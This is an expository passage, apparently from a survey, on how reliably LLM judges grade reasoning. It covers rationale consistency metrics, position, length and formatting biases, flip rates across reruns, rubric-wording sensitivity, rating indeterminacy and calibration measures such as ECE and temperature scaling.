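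Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred response B. The o3 model gave three of the expert's four reasons: the relative lengths of the ads, the missing name and response B's omission. The o3-mini model gave none of the four, and one of its own reasons was that response B carried the label "Under 100 Characters".

The example comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, who measured how many of people's reasons a judge gives. They started from pairs of responses for which experts had written out why they preferred one. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate, specific reasons and dropped vague or repeated ones. The judge then listed its own reasons, typically five, before its verdict. Another model compared every human reason i with every judge reason j and gave each possible match a score s_ij from 0 to 1. Each reason can count in only one match,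 so a judge can't earn credit for several human reasons with one broad statement. The resulting measure, Rationale Consistency, is

RC = (1/N) Σ [ max_π Σ_(i,j)∈π s_ij ] / |R_h|,

where π is a set of one-to-one matches, |R_h| is the number of human reasons for a pair, and the outer sum runs over all N pairs. On the ads, o3 scores 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4. Overall, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although the two chose the preferred response about equally often. The scores hardly changed when Wang and colleagues used a different model for the matching. They call the problem "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model hiding its aims, but their evidence shows only that models gave poor reasons for correct verdicts.

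Many developers reward a judge only for its verdict. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this kind of training made a judge better at predicting people's choices but made its reasons worse. Their consistency with human reasons fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share that cited specific evidence fell from 94% to 45%. The share that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

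The remedy they tried was to multiply the usual reward for the verdict, 1 or 0, by a score for the reasons:

AP = Σ_k P(k) · I(k) / |R_h|.

I(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human reason and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose the expert gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The score is (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If the matching reasons were fourth and fifth instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5)/4, or 0.16. If the verdict is wrong, the score is 0 regardless of the reasons.

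With this combined reward, consistency rose from 0.25 to 0.37, and 99% of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence. On creative writing, which the training data did not cover, consistency rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, although training on verdicts alone reduced it to 0.17. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

A judge can miss the expert's reasons and still give good ones, because a valid reason that the expert left out earns no credit. For example, one expert objected to hashtags in an ad. Plenty of ads have them, but a judge that saw no problem would lose a quarter of the available score. Judges were also limited to five reasons, while some experts gave seven, so a judge could score at most 5/7, or 0.71, on those pairs. A second expert would miss some of the first expert's reasons too, and it is hard to tell whether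 a score of 0.4 is low without knowing how many.

The stronger evidence doesn't depend on the expert's list. Vague reasons and one-sided praise are faults whatever the expert wrote. The combined reward also improved accuracy on JudgeBench, where the labels come from known answers instead of human preferences. Accuracy rose from 75.7% with the verdict reward alone to 82.0% for the larger of two judges, and from 70.0% to 79.1% for the smaller. Learning to give people's reasons therefore seems to have made the judges check responses more carefully. Comparing a judge's list with an expert's can't show whether the judge's reasons are faithful, meaning that they actually produced its verdict.

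*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found that checking whether a judge's reasons support its verdict rarely catches a wrong verdict. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, with a human preference and written reasons for each of five criteria. People read a sample of the judges' rationales without seeing the question or the responses, and said which verdict each rationale supported. When the judge's verdict differed from the human one, the rationale supported the judge's verdict 87% of the time and the human verdict 2%. An automatic check of a much larger set put the first figure at 66%, but it was less accurate than the human readers.

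By an automatic measure, the rationales for these wrong verdicts covered 21 to 23% of the human reasoning, compared with 36 to 39% for verdicts that matched the human ones. Part of that difference is unavoidable, because an argument for one response tends to leave out the points in favour of the other. "Wrong" also means only that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work a colleague had reviewed. Mikhailov and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have left out other valid reasons.

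### What people reward in a rationale

People may not prefer the rationale with sounder reasoning. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) studied which qualities predict people's choice between two rationales. They used 1,367 maths and logic questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses, and 80 from MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark. Three language models scored the responses on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers scored a random sample.

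For each set of scores, the researchers trained a model to predict people's choices. They ranked the qualities by their SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. Four sets of scores and two datasets gave eight rankings. Correctness was among the top five qualities in all eight, completeness in seven and plausibility in five. Plausibility means how convincing a rationale sounds, whether or not it is true.

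The SHAP values don't show that people prefer a wrong rationale that sounds convincing to a correct one that doesn't. Correct rationales usually sound plausible too, so the values can't establish whether correctness or plausibility influenced the voters. The models that scored the rationales may also have confused the two. Plausibility ranked first on both datasets when GPT-4o supplied the scores. With the researchers' own scores, it ranked second on Chatbot Arena and was not in the top five on MT-Bench.

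Some results look like noise. In two of the MT-Bench rankings, people seemed to prefer rationales that contradicted the question. A better test would use pairs in which the wrong rationale is the more plausible one, such as the cancelled sixes paired with a correct but awkward derivation. Raters who spend 5 to 15 minutes on each critique, as LMCA's do, should also be harder to mislead than visitors who vote quickly.

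### When people disagree

Disagreement between raters can hide a judge's mistakes. Suppose one person passes a rationale and another fails it. On such rationales, a judge that picks pass or fail at random will agree with each person about half the time, while the two people never agree with each other. If a dataset has many of these items, a very poor judge can look as good as a human rater.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated random labels and then with real judges. In MNLI, one of the datasets it used, five people decided whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This task is similar to checking whether a reasoning step is valid. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the people and for a prompted judge, Claude 3 Sonnet.

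| MNLI items | Share of items | People with each other | Judge with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of the five agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge appears to do slightly better than people over the whole dataset, but this is due to the items on which the raters disagreed. When all five raters gave the same answer, the judge gave a different one 11% of the time, and 20% of the time on SNLI, a similar dataset.

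The comparison on unanimous items slightly favors the human raters, because selecting items on which five people agreed guarantees them an alpha of 1, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed. But the human answer is least likely to be wrong on these items, so the judge's error rate of 11 or 20% is still a concern. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement separately for items on which people agree and items on which they don't. This requires several ratings per item, and most LMCA critiques have only one.

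Items that people disagree on are not necessarily difficult for judge models. Cong and colleagues estimated the rating each rater should give each summary, based on how good the summary was, how strict the rater was and which criterion was being rated. They counted a summary as difficult on a criterion, such as coherence, if its actual ratings were far from these estimates. Experts and the larger judge models were fairly close on how good the summaries were, but the correlation between their measures of difficulty was only 0.09.

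Deciding whether a summary was consistent with its article was harder for the full group of 17 judges than for people. By the study's cut-off, 75% of the summaries were difficult for the judges and 51% for people. Coherence was easier for the judges, with 35% of the summaries difficult for them and 57% for people. A developer who sent a human reviewer only the items that people disagree on would miss many that are difficult for the judge.

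### When more than one grade is defensible

Some disagreement is not error. A rubric may not cover a rationale that reaches a sound conclusion but skips a step, so a careful rater could defend either a pass or a fail. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when such a rater has to choose one, which they call forced choice.

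Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice grades cannot distinguish raters who disagree from raters who each find both grades defensible, unless the instructions tell raters what to do when several grades fit, for example by adding a "maybe" option for exactly that situation. A rationale gets about 50% passes if half the raters firmly pass it and half firmly fail it, but also if every rater thinks both grades are defensible and picks one at random.

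Their alternative is to ask each rater for a response set, meaning every grade the rater could defend. All the raters would include both "pass" and "fail" for the borderline rationale, while half would include each for the disputed one. The judge answers the same question, and its error is the average squared difference between its proportions and the raters'.

When judges must either pass or fail each rationale, agreement with human raters can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Suppose two judges recognise the same rationales as borderline, but one passes them and the other fails them. If human raters tend to fail borderline work, the stricter judge will show higher agreement, even though it is no better at identifying these cases.

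Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In a test on toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice, but its consistency with human decisions was about 30% worse than that of Mistral Small, which ranked second from last by forced choice and first by response sets.

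Giving judges an option for doubtful cases helps only if they use it. Mikhailov and colleagues allowed ties, and their annotators chose a tie in 95% of comparisons on safety and 72% of those on truthfulness. The judges chose ties much less often. On safety in Yoruba, three of the twelve judges agreed with the annotators only 6% of the time because they nearly always picked a winner.

Guerdan and colleagues' method covers only scales with separate options, so it doesn't cover LMCA's scores, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. But Cooper and colleagues remove one kind of indeterminacy by comparing only the product of strength and centrality.

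### Moving from model-written to human-written reasoning

Developers often test judges on text written by models, and the results may not hold for text written by people. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 high-school exam responses, 16 for each of 14 maths problems, and 224 solutions to the same problems by models instructed to write like students. Experts graded both sets by the same procedure. The table shows each judge's mean squared error and how often it was wrong by at least two points.

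| Judge | Squared error, model-written | Squared error, students | Off by 2 or more, model-written | Off by 2 or more, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 1.42 | 2.67 | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.24 | 2.96 | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 5.28 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.12 | 7.57 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

All four judges did worse on the students' work, although the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.2, which graded both kinds of work poorly. Noise in the human grades can't explain the errors. When a second person regraded 50 of the student responses, the two graders gave the same mark 82% of the time, never differed by two points or more, and had a mean squared difference of 0.18. The judges also had a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric for every problem, so a missing reference can't explain the gap either.

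One possible explanation is that students make less predictable mistakes than models do. The researchers had a small language model predict how each piece of reasoning would continue, and recorded the highest probability it gave to any token in each incorrect step. This probability averaged 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. The result fits the idea that judges are better at grading familiar mistakes, but a difference in averages does not show that the judges misgraded the least predictable steps.

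Untidy writing seems to matter less. The researchers rewrote 72 misgraded student responses in a standard format, and the judge was still wrong by at least two points on 64 of them. Changing the prompt didn't help much either. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of two-point errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8% when it was told to verify the work before grading. Even when shown two graded responses to the same problem, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus gave the exact mark less than 40% of the time.

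Many of the errors were about how strictly to mark. The researchers examined 64 responses on which Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how serious a mistake was, and the judge often gave partial credit after a calculation error where the rubric allowed none. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the logic. Training on the graders' own marks might correct this, as it did when the LMCA judge overrated bad critiques. But the same marking rules applied to the model-written solutions, so strictness can account for the gap only if these questions come up more often in students' work.

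Errors in data preparation may also have contributed to the gap. The students' handwriting went through text recognition and translation into English, and the researchers' checks could have missed some mistakes. The study used only 14 problems, so the gap could be larger or smaller in other areas of maths.

A judge can have more trouble with writing by models than with writing by people. Before its training, the LMCA judge overrated bad critiques by models more than bad critiques by people. Developers therefore can't assume that a judge tested on one kind of author will be too strict, too lenient or equally accurate with another. They need human ratings of the kind of text the judge will grade.

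## Whether the judge gives the same grade twice

Tests of agreement usually compare one grade from the judge with a human rating. But the judge might give a different grade if a developer ran it again, swapped the order of two rationales, reworded the rubric or tidied the formatting. None of this changes the quality of the reasoning, so a reliable judge should give the same grade each time.

### Running the judge again

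A language model usually picks each token at random, in line with its probabilities. A judge that writes a critique can therefore write a different one on the next run and reach a different verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The flip rate for a pair is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

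FR = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N,

where n_A, n_B and n_tie count the verdicts for each response and for a tie, and N is the total. If 43 of 50 verdicts favour A and 7 favour B, the flip rate is 14%, and two new runs would disagree about 24% of the time.

The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%, so a minority of unstable pairs raised the average. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1 mini's most common verdict received only 22 of 50 votes. Yagubyan showed the pairs in random order, so some flips may be due to order. Yagubyan also chose pairs of similar quality, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary pairs.

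Pointwise verdicts on a single criterion seem more consistent. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge decided three times whether a medical or scientific response met a criterion, and any two of its three verdicts matched about 95% of the time. But most verdicts were "present", so many would have matched by chance.

Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026) did this with a judge that decided whether two research hypotheses were equivalent, and a second run changed none of its 180 decisions. Yagubyan still found some flips at temperature zero, possibly because of small numerical differences between runs on the provider's servers. A judge that scores in a single pass, like the one trained on LMCA, samples no text, so its scores should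 hardly vary between runs.

Another remedy is to run the judge several times and take the majority verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 verdicts on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. Xu and colleagues had their FARE judges vote over 32 critiques, which raised accuracy by up to 3.3 points on one set of questions but slightly lowered it on a set of coding questions. Voting reduces random variation, but if a judge makes the same mistake on most runs, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

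### Swapping the order

A pairwise judge can favour a response because of its position. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), most judges preferred whichever response came first. Some newer judges prefer the second. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs of summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position.

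Judges differ widely in how often their verdicts change with the order of the options. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B changed 76% of its verdicts, Qwen3-4B 44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges that had to pick a winner changed between 24% and 53% of their verdicts. The most recent models change fewer. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, changed 12 to 20% of their preferences, although they were comparing 3D animations instead of rationales.

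The JudgeBench rule, under which a judge must pick the better response in both orders, is called consistent accuracy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) defines it as

Acc = (1/|P|) Σ 1[V̂(x) = V\*(x) and V̂(x̄) = V\*(x̄)],

where x is a pair in one order, x̄ is the same pair in the other order, V̂ is the judge's verdict, V\* is the right verdict and P is the set of pairs. The bracket counts as 1 if both verdicts are right and 0 otherwise.

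The chance level is 25% because a judge that guesses has a 50% chance of being right in each order, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This assumes that the two guesses are independent and that the judge never calls a tie. Other judges that know nothing about the reasoning get different scores:

| Judge's rule | Accuracy in one order | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess separately each time | 50% | 25% |
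| Always pick the first response | 50% | 0% |
| Always pick the longer response, when length is unrelated to quality | 50% | 50% |
| Guess evenly between first, second and tie | 33% | 11% |

A judge that scores 50% may therefore be consistently following an irrelevant feature. *mimeo* (2026) makes the related point that how often two verdicts match by chance depends on how often the judge calls a tie.

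Consistent accuracy is usually lower than ordinary accuracy. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs in each order could have a consistent accuracy anywhere from 40% to 70%, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same pairs in both orders. Xu and colleagues reported consistent accuracy for FARE on JudgeBench but accuracy in a single order on PPE Correctness, so comparing the two scores directly would be misleading.

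On JudgeBench, one response in each pair has a wrong answer, so Tan and colleagues treat a reversed verdict as a sign that the judge is guessing or can't tell the responses apart. In other comparisons, a reversal may only mean that the two rationales are equally good. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) recommends listing reversed pairs separately, because averaging the two orders would hide them. Consistency alone is a poor target, since a judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases* therefore also reports the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same winner twice.

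The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and call a tie if the verdicts disagree. This prevents position from deciding the result, but it doesn't help the judge recognise the better response. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested judges on 1,850 pairs, described averaging over both orders as "a robustness step rather than a source of accuracy".

Developers can also train the judge to ignore the order of the answers. *JudgeLM* (2023) added a copy of each training pair with the answers and their scores swapped. Written reasoning seems to help as well. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen3-4B kept the same verdict on 76% of reasoning questions when it answered directly and on 96% when it reasoned first.

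Order matters less when many comparisons contribute to one decision. *Joint Consistency* (2026) used pairwise verdicts on maths solutions to choose a final answer to each problem. The chosen answers were right 97.1% of the time when each pair was judged in both orders and 96.8% when it was judged in one. Individual verdicts could still have changed with the order, since these figures cover only the final answers.

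### Rewording the rubric

A judge model can grade the same explanation differently when the prompt changes, even if the task stays the same. In *Diagnostic Evaluation of LLMs’ Commonsense Reasoning Abilities*, a Tohoku University thesis, Brassard (2025) tested this on explanations of answers to commonsense questions. GPT-3.5 graded each explanation on eight criteria, including factual correctness and overall quality. Brassard then changed the prompt in six ways that should not have affected the grades.

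| Change to the prompt | All grades that changed | Overall ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add three meaningless criteria | 7.4% | 16.2% |
| Paraphrase slightly | 8.4% | 22.4% |
| Word the criteria at greater length | 10.3% | 26.4% |
| Repeat the instructions before each example | 13.0% | 35.4% |
| List the criteria in a different order | 13.7% | 40.6% |
| Put the instructions after the explanation | 18.3% | 45.8% |

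One of the meaningless criteria asked whether the explanation had "quibberfluff". On average, the six changes altered 11.8% of all grades and 31.1% of overall ratings. The overall rating had more room to change because it had five levels, while most of the other criteria were yes-or-no questions. It was also the least specific criterion, and a prompt's wording probably has more influence when the criterion gives little guidance.

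GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer judges may be less sensitive. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared a basic prompt with two more detailed ones, using models that included Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8%, but the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81% with the basic prompt to 52% with the longest. That works out at about 330 lenient and 76 strict errors with the basic prompt, and 249 and 226 with the longest. The judges were stricter with the longest prompt, which accuracy alone would not show.

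Yagubyan also compared two equivalent prompts and found that the majority verdict differed in 5 of the 20 cases tested. Each majority came from only 20 votes, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

A prompt's wording can affect which pairs are sensitive to order. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, swapping the hypotheses changed seven decisions under each of three prompts. The two prompts with rubrics had two of these pairs in common, and neither shared any with the prompt without a rubric. A developer who finds the order-sensitive pairs with one prompt therefore can't assume that the same pairs will be unstable with another.

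Brassard tried averaging the grades from several prompts, but this did not improve agreement with people. Most models agreed best with people when the prompt copied the human raters' guidelines word for word.

### Changing the style or length

A judge should also give the same grade when someone rewrites a rationale without changing its argument. The LMCA judge kept its advantage over its base model when tested this way, but presentation strongly affects other judges' grades.

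Soumik (2026), a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, measured how formatting and length affect the verdicts of five judges. The two responses in each test pair had the same content but differed in one feature, so the right verdict was a tie. In some pairs, one response used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. In others, one response was padded to almost three times the length of the other. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the response with the feature, minus the share in which it chose the other. If a judge chose markdown in 80% of pairs, plain prose in 10% and a tie in 10%, its score would be +0.70.

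| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97% of them. Some preference for markdown might be reasonable, because it can make text easier to read. The judges' length biases differ in direction, although Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs out of 50 and could be chance. When the longer response was complete and the shorter one was cut off, all five judges preferred the complete one at least 88% of the time.

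Position bias was no more than 0.04 for any judge, which seems to conflict with studies in which a quarter or more of verdicts changed with the order of the responses. But Soumik measured it on pairs of identical responses, where a judge can easily recognise a tie. The score is also zero if a judge picks the first response as often as the second. Order still mattered on ordinary pairs. When Soumik ran both orders and counted disagreements as ties, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 33% of pairs.

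Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, including a plain prompt, detailed criteria, step-by-step analysis, swapping the order of each pair, and combining several verdicts or judge models. On 400 pairs with human preferences, a prompt with both criteria and step-by-step analysis, run in both orders, performed best. It raised agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

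The method that improved agreement also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis alone reduced it to 0.49, and no method reduced length bias in all the judges. Soumik recommends removing the formatting before grading, which avoids relying on the judge to ignore it.

Judging each pair in both orders and counting disagreements as ties lowered every judge's accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which the worse response has superficial appeal. One response is always better in these pairs, so a tie is always wrong. A judge that picks the better response in only one order gets half credit on average if it sees a single order, but none if the disagreement counts as a tie. The drop therefore comes mostly from verdicts that already depended on the order.

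### Accuracy under different conditions

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a judge's accuracy under eight conditions instead of as one number. Four concern the type of error the judge has to catch: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim or an omitted qualification. Three apply the consistent-accuracy rule to changes in style, length and order. The eighth is whether the judge's written reason supports a correct verdict.

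To test these conditions, Li, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct explanation and a flawed one for each of 2,092 questions. Other versions had more polished wording, or padding that made the flawed explanation about twice as long. Most judges scored above 90% on most conditions, so the researchers also reported results on 245 questions that at least one judge had got wrong. The table shows how often four of the seven judges were right both before and after each change.

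| Judge | Polished wording | Padded flawed explanation | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 71% | 62% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 32% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 20% | 25% |

Llama was fairly accurate when only the style changed but did badly when the flawed explanation was longer, which fits the length bias that Soumik found. GPT-4o's score of 20% is weak evidence of a length bias, because the model had trouble with these questions in any form and caught only 41% of the invented facts. A judge can fail the rule because it lacks either ability or consistency.

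When judges were tested with the answer order swapped, their rankings were similar across six benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but their scores fell sharply on harder material. JudgeBench-Pro uses pairs like those in JudgeBench and adds features meant to mislead judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's consistent accuracy was 66% on JudgeBench and 16% on JudgeBench-Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 87% and 71%. A reliability test on ordinary text may therefore be a poor predictor of how a judge will handle text designed to get a high grade.

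On 30 pairs that tested for omitted qualifications, none of the seven judges did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best scored 57%. The pairs came from a set built without using the judges' errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on that set overall but scored 37% on omissions.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that gave every rationale a 3 would pass every test of repeats, order, wording and style. Brassard therefore also checked whether grades changed when they should, using edits that had changed people's ratings, such as turning "Smoke is capable of entering eye" into a statement that smoke cannot enter the eye. GPT-4, using the human guidelines, changed its factual accuracy grade for only 61% of the explanations whose facts had been altered, and missed the error in the rest.

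Judge models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression and explained its reasoning. Three senior law students and three judge models rated how comprehensive each step of the reasoning was. Both the students and the models compared the reasoning with the court's own, so the grading was not reference-free.

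The judge models agreed with each other more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students). But the judges' rank correlations with the students' average ratings were only 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges share a pattern of grading that differs from human judgement.

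Ratings with an alpha of 0.09 are a poor standard for testing a judge. Raina and colleagues respond that the students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and that alpha was low because most ratings were near the top of the scale. This defends the students, but their ratings are still a poor test, because if nearly all the responses deserve a 4 or 5, they differ too little in quality for a judge's scores to correlate with the differences.

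The correlations are much less damning than they first appear, because noise in the students' ratings limits how high they can go. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 would then be about two-thirds of the maximum, and Claude's 0.16 about one-third. This estimate is rough, and the true maximum may be higher, because alpha also counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

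The judges may share a bias, or they may be detecting real differences that were hidden by noise in the students' ratings. We can't tell which from these data. The judges were not more consistent than the students on conciseness, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. Both groups ranked the three prompts used to generate the reasoning in the same order of quality, so they agreed better on averages than on individual responses. At this level of noise, a human panel would need about 30 students to reach a reliability of 0.75. Choosing responses that differ more in quality would probably be a cheaper way to raise reliability.

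*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compares human scores with those of two small judges that run on a local computer. Nine people scored 300 short responses from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every response three times with the same rubric. The average correlation between pairs of human raters was 0.967, so the agreement ceiling was almost 1 and noisy ratings can't explain the results.

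| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people, all responses | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Correlation with people, reasoning questions | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average amount by which the judge scored too high | 23.0 | 9.5 |

Llama repeated its scores more often than Qwen but agreed less with human raters. The judges are old and small, and the responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, so the correlations are weak evidence of how well a current trained judge would do. But they show that a judge can give almost identical scores every time and still barely correlate with human ratings of reasoning. Averaging more runs of such a judge would not help, because if every score is 23 points too high, the average will be too.

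## Whether the judge's scores mean what they say

A judge's scores can rank rationales correctly and still be misleading as absolute values, for example when someone accepts every rationale that scores above 80 or uses the scores to report that 60% of a model's rationales are sound.

### Two kinds of calibration

A judge's scores are calibrated if the rationales it scores at 0.8 get an average rating of 0.8 from people. Its confidence is calibrated if the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a judge overrates weak rationales but reports low confidence whenever it does so, its scores are badly calibrated even though its confidence may be well calibrated. The two kinds of calibration are the same when the score is the probability that a rationale passes, because a score of 0.8 is then a "pass" with 80% confidence.

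To check a judge's confidence, researchers group its verdicts by confidence and count how many in each group match the human labels. The table shows these counts for 100 verdicts from a hypothetical judge.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal. This judge's points all lie below it, so the judge is overconfident. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

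ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is a group of verdicts and n is the total number. Here the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.17. The Brier score compares the confidence p_i in each verdict with the outcome o_i, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − o_i)².

This judge scores 0.259, where lower is better. Always claiming 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judge's confidence is worse than no information if taken at face value, even though its more confident verdicts are right more often.

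ECE can also make a judge look better than it is. The judge was right 64 times, so if it had reported 64% confidence in every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use that confidence to pick out the doubtful verdicts. ECE also depends on how the verdicts are grouped.

A judge can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) measures ranking by AUROC, the chance that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so distorting them without reordering them doesn't change it. Calibration matters once a developer sets a threshold. A developer who keeps every verdict with at least 80% confidence would expect no more than 20% of them to be wrong, but of the 80 such verdicts in the table, 27 (34%) are wrong.

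### The Counterexample Game

*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tests how well language models can refine a definition. One instance of a model proposes a counterexample, another repairs the definition, and the process repeats. For the definition "A game is an activity done for fun", the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. Five human raters and Claude Opus 4.5, acting as the judge, all accepted this counterexample. A later one was children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it on the grounds that psychologists and game theorists call make-believe a game, but four of the five human raters rejected it.

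The raters were the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students. They accepted 32% of 60 counterexamples on average, while Opus accepted 60%. Opus was much better at judging the relative seriousness of the flaws that the counterexamples revealed. Its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the human consensus, compared with 0.23 to 0.52 between pairs of people.

With five people and 60 counterexamples, there are 300 human verdicts to compare with those of Opus. The reported figures imply this breakdown:

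| | Person accepted | Person rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

A person agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one. A developer could therefore use Opus to discard bad counterexamples but not to confirm good ones.

The human ratings are an uncertain standard, because the raters often disagreed about validity (κ was between 0.10 and 0.38). Opus was also grading counterexamples written by another instance of Opus, and a judge may be more lenient with its own model's work. Drucker and Mahowald recommend treating Opus's acceptance rates in the rest of their study as upper bounds on what people would accept.

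### Recalibrating on a small labelled set

Recalibration replaces the judge's score with one fitted to a set of human labels. Based on the table, an acceptance by Opus becomes a 47% chance that a person would accept the counterexample, and a rejection becomes a 10% chance.

For a judge that gives probabilities, developers usually fit a simple curve. Temperature scaling turns a probability s into

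g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T),

where logit(s) = log(s / (1 − s)) and σ is the reverse operation, which turns the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. This makes the judge less confident but leaves 0.5 where it was, so it can't correct a judge that passes too many rationales at a cut-off of 0.5. Platt scaling uses σ(a · logit(s) + b), and the extra term b can shift all the scores up or down.

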